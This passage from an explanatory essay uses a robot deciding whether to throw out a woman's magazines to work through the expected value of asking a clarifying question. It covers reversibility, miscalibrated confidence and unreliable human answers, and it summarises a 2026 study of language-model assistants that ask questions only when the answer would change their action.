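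If p is the probability that she wants the magazines gone, asking is worth 10p − 1 and throwing them out is worth 30p − 20. Asking is therefore better than leaving them when p is above 10%, and better than throwing them out when p is below 95%. A question has no value if the answer wouldn't change what the robot does. Finding out why she bought the magazines might reveal a lot about her without helping the robot decide whether to throw them out.

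Being able to undo a mistake makes asking less useful. If the robot puts the magazines in a box by the door and she can easily take them back, the loss from a mistake might be only 2. Acting is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, slightly more than asking.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes this comparison in ordinary language. A language model lists what the user might want and scores how well each possibility fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. On a set of household tasks, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a system that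 always asked. When users could correct it afterwards, it often calculated that asking first would bring no benefit.

Models that simply reasoned before acting did worse, and the more effort they put into reasoning, the fewer questions they asked. More reasoning can help a robot interpret what the woman has already said, but the robot can't find out by reasoning alone that she promised the magazines to her sister.

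### When the probability or the answer is wrong

The rule works only if the robot's probabilities are reasonably accurate. A well-calibrated robot that reports 70% confidence is right about 70% of the time. Suppose it reports 97% in cases where the true figure is 70%. It will calculate that throwing the magazines out is worth 9.1 and asking only 8.7, so it will throw them out without asking. It will average 1, when asking would have averaged 6. If it reported 5%, it would leave the magazines alone and get 0. If it reported 80%, it would still ask, so the error would do no harm.

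Small errors matter more when mistakes are expensive. If the loss is L and a question costs c, the robot should ask rather than act whenever p is below

1 − c/L

For a loss of 20 and a cost of 1, this is 95%. For a loss of 200, which might be right if the pile contained her only copy of something, it is 99.5%. A robot would need very good calibration to tell 99% from 99.9%.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid the probabilities that a language model assigns to text, because typos or sentence length can change them. The scores they use instead could also be badly calibrated. The system can consider only the possibilities it has listed. If the woman wants to give the magazines to a school, and the robot asks only whether she wants to keep them, it may take her "no" as permission to throw them away.

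She may also give the wrong answer. Suppose her answer matches what she would want after thinking about it only 80% of the time, whichever that is. If the robot does as she says, asking is worth

0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3.4

That is less than 6 but still better than guessing. If her answers were right less than about 62% of the time, the robot would do better to throw the magazines out without asking. Asking again may not help much, because someone who hasn't thought about the question could give the same hasty answer twice.

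In the experiments by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, language models played the users, and the researchers told each model what its user wanted. Real people often don't know what they want. The woman may not decide how she feels about the magazines until she sees the empty shelf, in which case any answer she gives beforehand is unreliable. Arzberger and colleagues think people need help to reflect on their values in a particular situation, and a quick yes-or-no question gives them little of it.

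Asking people what they want can also prompt a polite answer instead of a true one. If a guest says no to food out of courtesy, a robot would learn more by bringing out some bread and cheese and seeing whether she eats.
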